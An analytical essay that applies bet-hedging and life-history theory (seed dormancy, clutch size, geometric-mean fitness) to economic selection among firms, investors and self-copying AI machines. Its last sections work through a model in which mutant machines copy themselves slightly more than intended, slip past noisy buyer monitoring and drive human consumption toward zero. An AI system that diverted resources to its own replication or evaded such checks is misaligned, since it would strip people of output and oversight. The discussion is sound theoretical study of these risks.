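In most of the models so far, an organism has the same prospects every year. In nature, a drought or a late frost can kill nearly all of a year's young, and organisms often cannot tell in advance which years will be bad.

This variation matters because offspring numbers multiply across generations. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares an individual that has two offspring, each of which has two, with one that has three offspring, each of which has one. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the first individual has four grandchildren and the second has three.

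The geometric mean is the constant factor that would give the same total growth as a varying series. For factors of 3 and 1 it is √3, or about 1.73, while for 2 and 2 it is 2. When the variation is small compared with the mean, a good approximation is

geometric mean ≈ mean − variance/(2 × mean).

Factors of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the approximation gives 1.75.

A type with lower average success can therefore outgrow one with higher average success. Suppose one type multiplies by 1.3 in good years and 1.1 in bad ones, and another by 2.1 and 0.5. The second has the higher average, 1.3 compared with 1.2. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, the first type has multiplied about 36 times and the second only 1.6 times. Biologists call a trait bet-hedging if it lowers average success but reduces its variation enough to raise the geometric mean.

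### Seeds that wait

Many desert annuals leave some seeds dormant in the soil even when conditions are good enough for them to germinate. Dan Cohen modelled this in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Each seed in the model either germinates, with a yield that depends on the year, or stays dormant and may decay.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates yields 10 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives the year with probability 0.9. If a fraction g of the seeds germinate, the number of seeds is multiplied by 10g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year and by 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one.

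| Share germinating (g) | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 80% | 8.18 | 0.18 | 4.18 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 9.55 | 0.05 | 4.80 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Full germination gives the highest average number of descendants, but the first bad year ends the lineage. Over ten years, one seed of this type has an expected 5¹⁰ descendants, or nearly ten million. The average comes entirely from the one chance in 1,024 that all ten years are good, which would leave ten billion seeds. A lineage in which 45 percent of seeds germinate each year grows about 92-fold over ten years if five of those years are bad.

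The simple approximation fails here because the variation is so large. For full germination, it gives a geometric mean of 2.5, but the true value is zero.

If good years have probability p, each germinated seed yields Y seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and dormant seeds survive with probability s, the best share to germinate is

g = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s).

When the yield is large, the second term almost disappears. The best share is then roughly the probability of a good year, a result of Cohen's that Rees (1994) describes. Raising the good-year yield from 10 seeds to 100 increases the best share only from 45 percent to just under 50 percent, because a bigger harvest does not protect the lineage in a bad year. The Kelly rule, which tells an investor how much to stake on a repeated gamble, follows the same logic.

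The advantage of waiting depends on how severe the bad years are. If a germinated seed still yields an average of 0.3 seeds in a bad year, the best share of seeds to germinate rises to 70 percent. Once the bad-year yield exceeds about 0.47, all the seeds should germinate, even though a good year is about twenty times as productive as a bad one.

### Great tits and bad years

Laying a smaller clutch every year could also be a form of bet-hedging. Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins (1987) examined 4,489 great tit clutches laid in Wytham Woods from 1960 to 1982. The average clutch was 8.53 eggs, but the most productive clutch size, known as the Lack clutch, was 12.

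Selection should close such a large gap if clutch size is inherited. *Directional Selection and Clutch Size in Birds* (1990) cites evidence that clutch size is significantly heritable and that selection favours larger clutches in many bird populations. Yet several long-term studies, including the one by Boyce and Perrins, found no evolution toward larger clutches.

Boyce and Perrins proposed that large clutches produce the most recruits on average but do worst in bad years, so a smaller clutch has the highest geometric mean. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and a small clutch gives each parent 0.6 recruits in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one, while a large clutch gives 0.9 and 0.2. The large clutch has the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.50. But if parents die after breeding, selection favours the small clutch because its geometric mean is higher, 0.49 compared with 0.42.

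But great tits can breed again, and a parent's survival makes the lineage less dependent on each year's young. If 60 percent of parents survive every year, the yearly factors are 1.2 and 1.0 for the small clutch and 1.5 and 0.8 for the large one. The product is 1.2 in both cases, so the two clutches do equally well. With higher adult survival, the large clutch does better. Bad years therefore explain small clutches better in short-lived birds than in long-lived ones, unless those years also kill many adults.

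Godfray and colleagues accepted that the proposal could explain the gap in great tits. But they objected that biologists had barely explored how to define fitness for a population of mixed ages in a varying environment, and they thought Boyce and Perrins's definition needed further study.

Their review also describes an explanation that does not depend on differences between years. A female may be unable to lay an exact number of eggs, or some eggs may be infertile. Suppose half the chicks survive in any brood of up to six, but none survive in a brood of seven. Suppose also that a bird is equally likely to lay the number she aims for, one more or one fewer. She then averages about 1.8 surviving chicks if she aims for six and 2.5 if she aims for five. Aiming for five gives the higher arithmetic mean, so selection would favour it even if every year were the same.

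The gap could also arise because each female lays as many eggs as she can raise, as Pettifor's experiments suggest. Price and Liou, whom Godfray and colleagues cite, showed that selection can seem to favour large clutches indefinitely if it acts on a trait that offspring do not inherit, such as how well fed a female is. Well-fed females lay more eggs and raise more young, but their daughters are no better fed than other females, so the average clutch does not grow.

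If bad years explain small clutches, the advantage of a large brood should shrink or reverse in harsh conditions. Bliard and colleagues found no such change in 58 years of records from the same wood. The correlation between brood size and recruits stayed close to zero whatever the weather, population density or beech crop. This is only moderate evidence against the bad-years explanation, because the correlation has the limits noted earlier and these measures may have missed what made some years worst for large broods.

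Small clutches can also do better on average. In the simulations in *Multitasking and the evolution of optimal clutch size in fluctuating environments*, birds with large clutches did slightly better on average in long breeding seasons but worse in short ones. They took longer to prepare for each attempt and made fewer attempts, so they were more likely to waste time and energy. Bet-hedging cannot explain small clutches when they already do better on average.

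Parents can also lay enough eggs for a good year and reduce the brood if the year is bad. Burying beetles lay a similar number of eggs on mice of different sizes, then eat larvae until the number left matches the food available. Many birds start incubating before they finish laying, so the last chick hatches late and small and starves first when food is short. However, in the experiments that Godfray and colleagues reviewed, making all the chicks hatch together often did no harm. One study found that hatching together reduced survival and growth, but only when food was scarce.

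### Variable survival of young and adults

Unpredictability can also change what share of its resources a parent should put into breeding. In a second 1974 paper, Schaffer showed that variable survival of the young favours lower reproductive effort, while variable survival of adults favours higher effort.

The earlier model of reproductive effort illustrates both results. A female with effort E again has F = √E surviving daughters, and her own probability of survival is P = 0.5(1 − E²). If every year is the same, the best effort is 0.63. Now suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that the number of surviving daughters is 80 percent above its average in good years and 80 percent below it in bad ones. The effort with the highest geometric mean is then 0.45. If adult survival varies by the same percentage instead, the best effort is 0.70.

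The average values of F and P at each level of effort are the same in all three cases. When the young have uncertain prospects, a parent that keeps more for itself can breed again after a bad year, and its young are spread over several years. For this reason, biologists often consider repeated breeding a possible form of bet-hedging, since a lineage that breeds only once dies out if all its members breed in the same bad year. When the adults' survival is uncertain instead, putting more effort into daughters is safer.

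Schaffer's model omits crowding, which can reverse its result, as it did in Benton and Grant's simulations. To predict whether reproductive effort will increase or decrease, researchers therefore need to know how survival varies at each age and what limits the population.

### When does the geometric mean predict the winner?

According to Frank, the rule that selection maximizes the geometric mean "misleads as often as it helps". It holds in special cases, and the most important condition is that members of the same type have good and bad luck together.

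In the seed example, a bad year affects every plant at once. If instead each seed lands in its own spot, and half of the spots are good every year, full germination multiplies a large population by about 5 every year, with almost no variation. Any seed that stays dormant lowers this factor, so it is best for all the seeds to germinate, even though each one still has the same 50 percent chance of yielding 10 or nothing.

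Spreading seeds over more places reduces the need to spread their germination over time. If the seeds spread evenly each year over two valleys with independent weather, both valleys fail in only a quarter of years, and the best share to germinate rises from 45 percent to about 71 percent.

Frank expresses this with an equation. For each type, let μ be the average reproductive success of an individual and σ² its variance. Let q be the type's share of the population, and ρ the correlation between the success of different individuals of that type. If average success is close to 1, fluctuations are small and the two types' fortunes are unrelated, type 1 tends to increase when

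μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂².

If all members of a type have the same luck, ρ is 1. If the two types are also equally common, each side becomes the average minus half the variance, which approximates the geometric mean. If individuals in a large population have independent luck, ρ is close to zero and the type with the higher arithmetic average wins.

The shares appear in the equation because selection acts on success relative to the population average, which includes the type itself. Suppose one type leaves two offspring per individual and the other leaves one. The first type's success is 1.82 times the population average if it makes up a tenth of the population, but only 1.05 times if it makes up nine tenths. A common type therefore increases its share only slightly in a good year, so variation harms it more than it harms a rare type. In a single large population, one type still eventually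 takes over, more likely the one with the higher geometric mean. If individuals compete within many separate patches, the advantage of being rare can keep both types in the population.

The same reasoning applies to how an animal divides its time between two ways of finding food. In Frank's example, the first gives an average return of 1.00 and the second 0.98, each with a variance of 0.1, and the two vary independently. Using only the first gives a geometric mean of about 0.95. An animal that splits its time 60:40 between them has a slightly lower average, 0.992, but about half the variance, and its geometric mean is 0.966. Yet if each animal's luck is independent of the others' and offspring increase in proportion to food, selection favours using only the first.

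Selection can even favour risk-taking. An animal that needs 10 units of food to breed does better with an even chance of 5 or 15 units than with a guaranteed 8. In the simulations in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019), such risk-taking evolved when individuals' outcomes were less closely correlated.

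A higher geometric mean does not guarantee a better chance of avoiding extinction either. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated three kinds of population, each starting with 100 individuals and having good and bad generations at random. All three had the same geometric mean, about 0.775, but different amounts of variation. After 15 generations, the most variable kind, with growth factors of 1.2 in good generations and 0.5 in bad ones, had the most survivors. All three were shrinking, and a population that shrinks steadily cannot be rescued by a run of good years because it never has one.

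In another simulation, a bet-hedging type survived better than a specialist with a higher average for the first 30 generations, but slightly worse after 40. These reversals occurred in populations that were almost certain to die out, in a model with no competition between types, so they do not show that hedging fails in a thriving population. Okabe and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Weissman and others, in which the type with the lower geometric mean could be more likely to take over a population of about 100 when the two types' means differed by about 0.01.

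### Evidence from desert annuals

The best-known field evidence for bet-hedging comes from winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert. Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarizes 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, where growing-season rainfall makes reproduction vary widely from year to year. Some species respond to rainfall much more strongly than others. If dormancy is a hedge, the species with the most variable success should germinate the smallest share of their seeds, and the records show this pattern.

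A comparison between species cannot establish the cause by itself, because species with variable success may also differ in other ways that affect germination, such as how well their dormant seeds survive. In the version of Cohen's model where a bad year yields 0.3 seeds, 70 percent of seeds should germinate if 90 percent of dormant seeds survive, but all seeds should germinate if only half of dormant seeds survive. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* makes the related point that the value of delaying germination depends on the risks to both buried and fresh seeds, and on traits that affect the plant later in life.

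Seeds may also respond to information that Cohen's simplest model leaves out. If a heavy autumn rain makes a good growing season more likely, a plant can gain by germinating more of its seeds after one, which biologists call predictive germination. This can make germination vary widely between years without any hedging. A plant that could predict the season perfectly would have no reason to hold seeds back in a good one.

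Gremer, Kimball and Venable tested both explanations in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*. They used long-term records of 12 species to calculate the best germination fractions and compared these with the plants' actual fractions. This is a stronger test than a correlation between species because it uses each species' own survival and yield to calculate how much that species should hold back. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies* describes bet-hedging through delayed germination as clearly demonstrated in these plants.

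The evidence is weaker for many other organisms. Annual killifishes live in temporary pools, and their embryos survive the dry season in the mud. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports that the embryos' speed of development does not vary more where rain is less predictable. One might expect it to, because variation would leave some embryos ready whenever the rain came. Variation among offspring is therefore not enough to show that a species is hedging. Researchers also need to show that the variation lowers average success and raises long-run growth in the conditions where the species lives.

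## What in an economy corresponds to reproductive effort?

A firm can hold back some of its resources instead of expanding, much as a plant can keep some of its seeds dormant. It can use its income to build new factories, repair old ones, add to its reserves or pay its owners. Some writers on AI argue that competition will eventually leave only the firms, funds or AI agents that reinvest everything they earn. Whether life-history theory contradicts this argument depends on what counts as reinvestment.

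An agent's reinvestment rate is the share of its income that it puts back into its productive stock, including upkeep and reserves. Consumption is spending that adds nothing to the spender's later survival or growth.

### The argument for maximal reinvestment

The argument starts from the premise that some agents consistently reinvest more of their income than others. Those agents accumulate capital faster, so their share of all capital grows. Eventually, only those with the highest reinvestment rate own more than a negligible share.

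These premises resemble the conditions for natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions, which are that individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. AI systems would meet these conditions if many developers made systems with different features and competition determined which features became common. But octopuses and redwoods both meet them despite reproducing very differently, so the conditions alone do not show how much reinvestment selection will favour.

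The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that saving by the rich used to limit its own effects. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages. Once machines can replace labour, this correction would stop. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same.

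The argument holds only if differences in saving last, so commitment matters. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, but a trust can restrict what they spend, and an AI agent might follow a fixed policy indefinitely. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could stop the heaviest savers from outgrowing everyone else by setting a minimum spending rate, like the 5 percent of assets that American foundations must spend each year.

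The winners in their account are mostly people and the institutions they set up. A critic replying to the essay expects AIs to own the capital instead, because rapid change will create new kinds of capital that AIs understand better than people do. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that AI firms will face unusually fast selection because they can copy themselves whole. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who explains that successful human corporations have not done this because they consist of people rather than easily copied parts. Copying would make a firm's characteristics heritable, but a firm could inherit a policy of caution as easily as one of rapid expansion.

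### Three meanings of maximal reinvestment

"Maximal reinvestment" can mean full expansion, in which an agent puts all its income into new copies or new capacity as soon as it can. This corresponds to a reproductive effort of 1 in biology. Life-history theory contradicts the claim that full expansion must win, because maximum effort gives the fastest growth only under particular conditions, such as those that favour semelparity.

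It can also mean growth-maximizing reinvestment, in which all income goes to whatever most increases long-run growth, including upkeep and reserves. This corresponds to the division of resources that gives an organism the highest fitness. Life-history theory supports this version, but only because selection favours the fastest long-run growth by definition. The theory contributes a way to work out which division achieves that growth.

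Finally, it can mean zero consumption. In the Y-model, everything an organism acquires goes to reproduction or survival, so nothing corresponds to consumption. A bird that regularly burned energy on flights that brought it no food, safety or mates would tend to leave fewer descendants than one that did not. Selection should therefore remove such consumption if the tendency is heritable and the loss is large enough to outweigh chance. But an agent that consumes nothing can still grow slowly if it divides its income badly.

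Spending that looks like consumption may also have a return. High pay may keep skilled staff from leaving, and regular dividends may persuade investors to supply more capital. To the extent that such spending helps the firm survive or grow, it is not consumption under the definition used here.

### Three firms

Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year. Firm A puts all of this income into expansion and loses 15 percent of its capital each year to breakdowns and accidents. Firm B spends 5 of the 20 points on upkeep and loses only 3 percent. Firm C spends the same on upkeep but also consumes 2 points. B's capital grows by 15 percent through expansion and then shrinks by 3 percent, so its growth factor is 1.15 × 0.97, or about 1.116.

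| Firm | Expansion (points) | Upkeep (points) | Consumption (points) | Stock lost each year | Growth factor | Share of combined capital after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 1.02 | 1% |
| B | 15 | 5 | 0 | 3% | 1.116 | 70% |
| C | 13 | 5 | 2 | 3% | 1.096 | 29% |

If the firms start with equal capital, B soon outgrows both rivals. A and B both reinvest all their income, but A puts 100 percent of its income into expansion and B puts in 75 percent. This share is the counterpart of reproductive effort. C consumes a tenth of its income and still grows faster than A. It could consume almost half and keep pace with A.

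B's advantage over A depends on how much loss upkeep prevents. If A lost 7 percent of its stock a year instead of 15, it would grow as fast as B, and with smaller losses it would grow faster. Upkeep is worthwhile only when it is cheaper than replacing what would otherwise break. A surviving plant may be worth dozens of seeds, but, as in Cole's original comparison, a new machine that works as well and lasts as long as an old one is worth exactly the same.

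Some losses do not depend on upkeep. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. If new and old chips become obsolete at the same rate, obsolescence slows every firm's growth by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. If old chips lose value faster than new ones, repairing them becomes less worthwhile and the best policy moves toward A's.

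C's capital grows about 98-fold in the first 50 years even as its share falls behind B's, so consumption alone does not drive C out of business. But the return on capital may also fall as the economy fills up. If it falls to about 8.1 percent while the other figures stay the same, B holds steady, C shrinks by 2 percent a year and A shrinks by 8 percent. To survive, C needs a return of about 10.1 percent and A needs 17.6 percent. This matches the pessimization principle of Metz and colleagues, since the winning type leaves conditions too poor for its rivals.

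### Reserves and the Kelly rule

Each of the three firms has the same results every year. When results vary from year to year, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of yearly growth, as it does for desert annuals, and holding reserves can raise that mean. Under the Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly published in 1956, a bettor chooses the stake that gives the highest geometric mean.

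Suppose a bet pays even money and the gambler wins 60 percent of the time. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but the first loss leaves the gambler with nothing. If the gambler stakes 40 percent of current wealth each time, wealth shrinks slightly in the long run. At the Kelly stake of 20 percent, wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. The gambler consumes none of the other 80 percent, so the reinvestment rate is still 100 percent.

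For an investor, a simple version of the rule is to divide savings among assets in proportion to their expected future payouts. In *Dreamtime Finance*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that funds that nearly follow this rule and reinvest most of their gains will come to dominate financial markets unless the world coordinates to block them. He adds that markets are still far from that state, because price changes in broad classes of assets such as land do little to predict their later payouts.

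The mathematical support for this prediction mostly concerns how to invest savings rather than how much to save. In their survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley note that one prominent group of models assumes that all investors reinvest all their winnings, or the same fraction of them. The Kelly investor wins in these models by choosing better assets. The models cannot show that heavy savers beat light ones, because everyone saves at the same rate.

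Blume and Easley also describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) on firms whose owners decide how much profit to withdraw. The policy that maximizes the expected value of dividends, with later dividends counting for less, caps the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it.

For example, suppose a firm gains one unit of capital in 60 percent of years and loses one in the rest. If it starts with 5 units and never pays a dividend, it has an 87 percent chance of never going bankrupt. If the owners withdraw everything above 5 units, the firm is certain to fail eventually, after 74 years on average. But the owners may not have failed, because they may have invested the dividends in other firms. A dividend counts as consumption only if its recipient spends it unproductively.

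### Do markets select for saving?

Economists have compared markets to natural selection since at least 1950, when Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whether through skill or luck. Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend models in which every firm maximizes profit. Alchian was more cautious, comparing competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Likewise, selection can only favour the highest reinvestment rate among existing agents, which may be well below 100 percent.

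The clearest result on saving comes from a model that Lawrence Blume and David Easley published in 1992. Traders buy securities that each pay out in one possible future state of the world, and their choices affect prices. Each trader has a savings rate, meaning the share of wealth (not income) saved, and a rule for dividing savings among the securities. A trader who has the highest savings rate and divides savings according to the true probabilities of the states eventually owns everything, if no one else follows an equally good rule.

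Saving more can make up for worse judgment. Suppose two states are equally likely. One trader saves 95 percent of wealth and divides it equally between them, while another saves 98 percent but mistakenly divides it 60:40. The second trader wins in the long run. With a 70:30 division, the first trader wins because the second trader's mistake outweighs the extra saving.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled firms that cannot borrow or sell shares. Each firm has one owner, who lives forever, has perfect foresight, and decides every year how much revenue to consume and how much to reinvest in the firm. An owner's discount factor is the weight they give to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. If one owner's discount factor multiplied by their return on investment is consistently higher than another's, the second owner's share of capital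 falls toward zero.

Suppose a patient owner has a discount factor of 0.99 and multiplies invested capital by 1.16 a year, while a less patient owner has a discount factor of 0.95 and multiplies it by 1.20. In a common version of the model, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, owners invest a share of their wealth equal to their discount factor and consume the rest. The patient owner's capital then grows by a factor of about 1.148 a year, faster than the other's 1.14 despite the less productive technology. The less patient owner prefers to consume more now, which is not a mistake.

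Even the patient owner consumes 1 percent of wealth each year. The model requires every discount factor to be below 1, so every owner consumes something. An AI agent that only wanted to accumulate capital would not fit this assumption, and with the same 16 percent return it would outgrow both owners.

Selection in these models may also never settle on one type of firm. Growing firms change prices, and this can change which firms are most profitable, much as crowding can change which organisms are fittest. Blume and Easley give examples in which the economy cycles indefinitely. According to their survey, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

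Other results depend on complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. In such markets, only traders with correct beliefs survive if everyone has the same discount factor and total consumption has an upper limit. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists circumstances in which this can fail, including incomplete markets and consumption that grows too quickly. Many people expect advanced AI to cause fast growth, so the result may not apply to the economies that the argument for maximal reinvestment is about.

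Incomplete markets can even favour irrational investors. If optimists bid up an asset's price, rational traders may decide that saving is no longer worthwhile and consume more, while the optimists keep saving and end up with the wealth. LeBaron (2010) simulated a simple financial market and found that wealth moved toward investors with good forecasts when all investors had the logarithmic preferences that lead to Kelly-style investing. With other preferences, wealth moved toward investors whose forecasting methods were far from the best.

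If reinvestment gives savers such a large advantage, heavy savers should already own most of the world's wealth. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that returns on investment have long been well above the economy's growth rate. Suppose a fund started with a thousandth of the world's wealth and earned and reinvested 5 percent a year, while the world's wealth grew by 3 percent a year. The fund would own half of that wealth in about 320 years, provided its growth did not lower returns.

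Hanson suggests three reasons why this has not happened. Children share only half of a parent's genes, so evolution may have led people to value spending on the next generation about half as much as spending on themselves. With 30-year generations, that is a discount rate of about 2.3 percent a year. People may also be bad at long-term planning. The third explanation, which Hanson favours, is that cultures may not yet have found reliable ways to hold assets for centuries. AI agents that could copy themselves exactly and follow plans reliably might overcome all three obstacles, but taxes, theft and war could still interrupt their growth.

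### Can patience spread through inheritance?

Selection on saving could also work through how many children patient people have. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2024) argues that it has done so for centuries. Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates fell from around 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today. In a standard model, the rate equals the growth rate of consumption minus the natural logarithm of the discount factor. If consumption does not grow, a fall from 10.5 to 2.5 percent requires the discount factor to rise from about 0.90 to 0.975.

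Stefanski and Trew's explanation assumes that patience varies between people and that children tend to inherit it. In the basic model, parents value their own consumption, the size of their family and their children's future welfare. Children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents choose to have more of them. Each child inherits its parent's patience exactly, although a later version allows imperfect inheritance. The researchers use modern survey data to set the spread of patience in the model, and find that selection can explain most of the fall in interest rates.

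This shows that selection could be strong enough, but not that it was the cause. Evidence that patient people have more children comes from a few modern studies, including ones in Bangladesh, India and Germany, and the relationship may have been different in medieval Europe. The process would also be slow, since most people still consume much of their income after seven centuries of selection.

*Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) describes Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart as among the first to ask what rate of saving between generations would evolve. In their earlier model, some consumption is productive because a family line grows faster when its members consume more. A family that saved all its income and bought no food would soon die out. Economists count food for children as consumption, but in life-history terms much of it is reproductive effort or maintenance.

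Someone who saves in order to consume later can outcompete less patient people without giving up consumption forever. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey imagined a society of patient and impatient people that would end with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

### Where firms differ from organisms

Investors can buy and sell shares in firms, but animals cannot trade shares in their bodies or offspring. Blume and Easley point out that once firms can raise money from outside, selection acts on investors' decision rules instead of the firms' own. An unprofitable firm can survive for as long as investors keep funding it. When a firm fails, other firms can buy its machines, whereas most of what an animal has invested in its own body is lost to its lineage when it dies.

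Pooling also changes how much risk is worthwhile. Suppose a business is equally likely to multiply its capital by 1.8 or by 0.6 each year. An investor with everything in one such business has a long-run annual growth factor of about 1.04. One who spreads the same money evenly over 100 businesses with independent luck, and rebalances each year, has a factor of almost 1.20. The businesses then need little reserve capital, as long as the investor can put money back into those that do badly. This is like Frank's result that variation matters less when members of the same type have independent luck. Neither pooling nor insurance removes the risk of a crash that hits every business at once, so someone must still hold reserves against that.

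Firms also do not have to age. A firm that can replace each worn part has no reason for terminal investment, such as spending its reserves on one last expansion. Human corporations may deteriorate anyway, which Branwen suggests is because they cannot reliably reproduce their culture as their staff change. An AI firm could restore its software from an exact copy, though this would not protect it from becoming obsolete.

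The largest difference may be that firms can copy a strategy without descending from the firm that invented it. Suppose firms like B start with 1 percent of all capital and firms like C have the rest. B's strategy would take about 260 years to reach half of all capital through growth alone. If a tenth of the capital still following C's strategy switched to B's every year, B's would pass half within seven years. Copying can spread a strategy much faster than selection on capital does, and it can remove the differences between firms that selection depends on.

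Some strategies are easier to copy than others, because owners have different goals. Firm A's owner would gain from adopting B's upkeep, whether they spent the extra income on expansion or consumption. C's owner already uses B's upkeep, but would have to consume less to grow as fast as B. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that shares of wealth will stay roughly fixed after AI takes over all labour, because everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. But equal returns keep shares fixed only if everyone also saves at the same rate. Even if good advice spread the best methods of upkeep and investment to every owner, those who wanted to consume more would still lose share to those who wanted to consume less.

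## Do models of selection among AI systems predict maximal reinvestment?

In the economic models described so far, owners decide how much to consume, and those who consume more lose share. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an economy where every owner wants consumption goods but machines decide how to divide their output. Unless buyers understand the machines perfectly, people consume nothing in the model's only stable outcome.

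### Machines that copy themselves

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good. Machines use electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce output. Each machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes consumption goods. A machine of type h turns the first h units of its output into copies of itself, including its software, and the rest into consumption goods. People own the firms and choose how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always switch a machine off, but they can't rewrite its software.

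Suppose H machines share 100 units of electricity equally and together produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output each round. The economy must replace all H machines every round, and people consume the rest. The table compares the economy that leaves the most for people with the one that sustains the most machines.

| | Most consumption | Most machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 300 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 0.33 |
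| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| Total output | 200 | 300 |
| Output that replaces machines | 100 | 300 |
| Output that people consume | 100 | 0 |

In the efficient economy, the one with the most consumption, each machine makes one copy of itself and one consumption good. Now suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods. If all machines get the same electricity, the ordinary ones stay constant in number while the mutants increase by 10 percent a round. If the mutants start as a thousandth of all machines, they make up half after about 73 rounds.

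As machines become more numerous, each gets less electricity, and less output is left for people. Mutants that copy themselves even more can then spread. The process ends at 300 machines, when each produces only enough to replace itself. A machine that still made consumption goods would leave less than one copy, and its line would die out. This fits the pessimization principle of Metz and colleagues, since the machines that remain have reduced the electricity per machine to the lowest level that any machine can survive on.

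### How much do buyers need to know?

Whether mutants spread depends on what buyers can learn about a machine's software. If buyers understand the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. In the efficient economy of the example, an ordinary machine, a consumption good and a unit of electricity each cost 1. Suppose machines that make more than one copy sell for nothing. A firm could then get the mutant for free, but running it would use electricity costing 1 and produce consumption goods worth 0.9 and copies worth nothing. The firm would therefore leave the mutant switched off, and the mutant would make no copies.

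Buyers' perfect knowledge of the software makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If every type of machine sold for 1, the mutant's output would be worth as much as an ordinary machine's, and firms would have no reason to switch it off. Ely and Szentes prove that every equilibrium is efficient when buyers understand the software, but only some systems of prices keep mutants from spreading. When buyers know nothing about the software, all machines have the same price and get the same amount of electricity, so only the economy without consumption is stable.

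Their main result concerns the cases in between. Before buying a machine, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies its maker produced. Suppose the signal's error never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. An ordinary machine's signal then lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers know that a machine with a signal above 1.1 comes from a mutant, but they treat any machine with a signal in that range as ordinary.

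If the error has a triangular distribution, a mutant that makes 1.1 copies is detected half the time. If buyers scrap its copies whenever this happens, its growth factor is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and it dies out. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5 percent of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads. When the extra copying is small enough, the risk of detection is smaller than the reproductive advantage. More accurate signals reduce the amount of extra copying that can spread, but unless the signals are perfect, some always can.

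This result depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant with 1.01 copies would be detected 5 percent of the time, and its growth factor could fall to 0.96. No mutant could then spread if buyers always scrapped the machines they detected. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its limit. This is reasonable for many measurements, but the claim that any imperfection is enough requires it.

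The result also leaves out how quickly mutants spread. In the example, the mutant with 1.01 copies takes about 140 rounds to double its share while rare. If the largest error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and buyers again scrap every mutant they detect, even the fastest-spreading mutant takes about 14,000 rounds to double. Better monitoring could therefore delay the problem for a very long time, depending on how long a round lasts.

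The proof also does not cover what happens after mutants become common. It shows that rare mutants can destabilize the efficient economy but not the economy with no consumption. It does not show that the first economy must turn into the second. People would notice falling consumption long before it reached zero, but in the model they have no way to respond together. Firms in the model also cannot replace a new machine's software with an archived copy of the original. If they could do this cheaply, mutations would not pass from one machine to the next, so selection would have no inherited differences to act on.

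### What if machines lasted longer?

The equations imply that each machine lasts for one round, like an annual plant that breeds once and dies. After using a machine, a firm has only the machine's copies to sell, and the economy must build H new machines to have H machines in the next round. In the notation of the earlier model of reproductive effort, λ equals F because the survival term P is always zero.

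The model therefore cannot separate the three meanings of maximal reinvestment. Without upkeep or reserves, a machine that makes no consumption goods puts everything into growth, which is the same as putting everything into copies. The model would need a survival term to show which of these selection would still favor if machines could last.

Suppose a machine that spends u units of output on upkeep survives to the next round with probability √u. Its growth factor is the number of copies it makes plus this probability. For any given output of consumption goods, this factor is highest when the machine spends 0.25 units on upkeep, which gives it a 50 percent chance of surviving. Copying errors can now change upkeep as well as the number of copies, and selection favours machines that spend 0.25 units on upkeep over machines that spend nothing.

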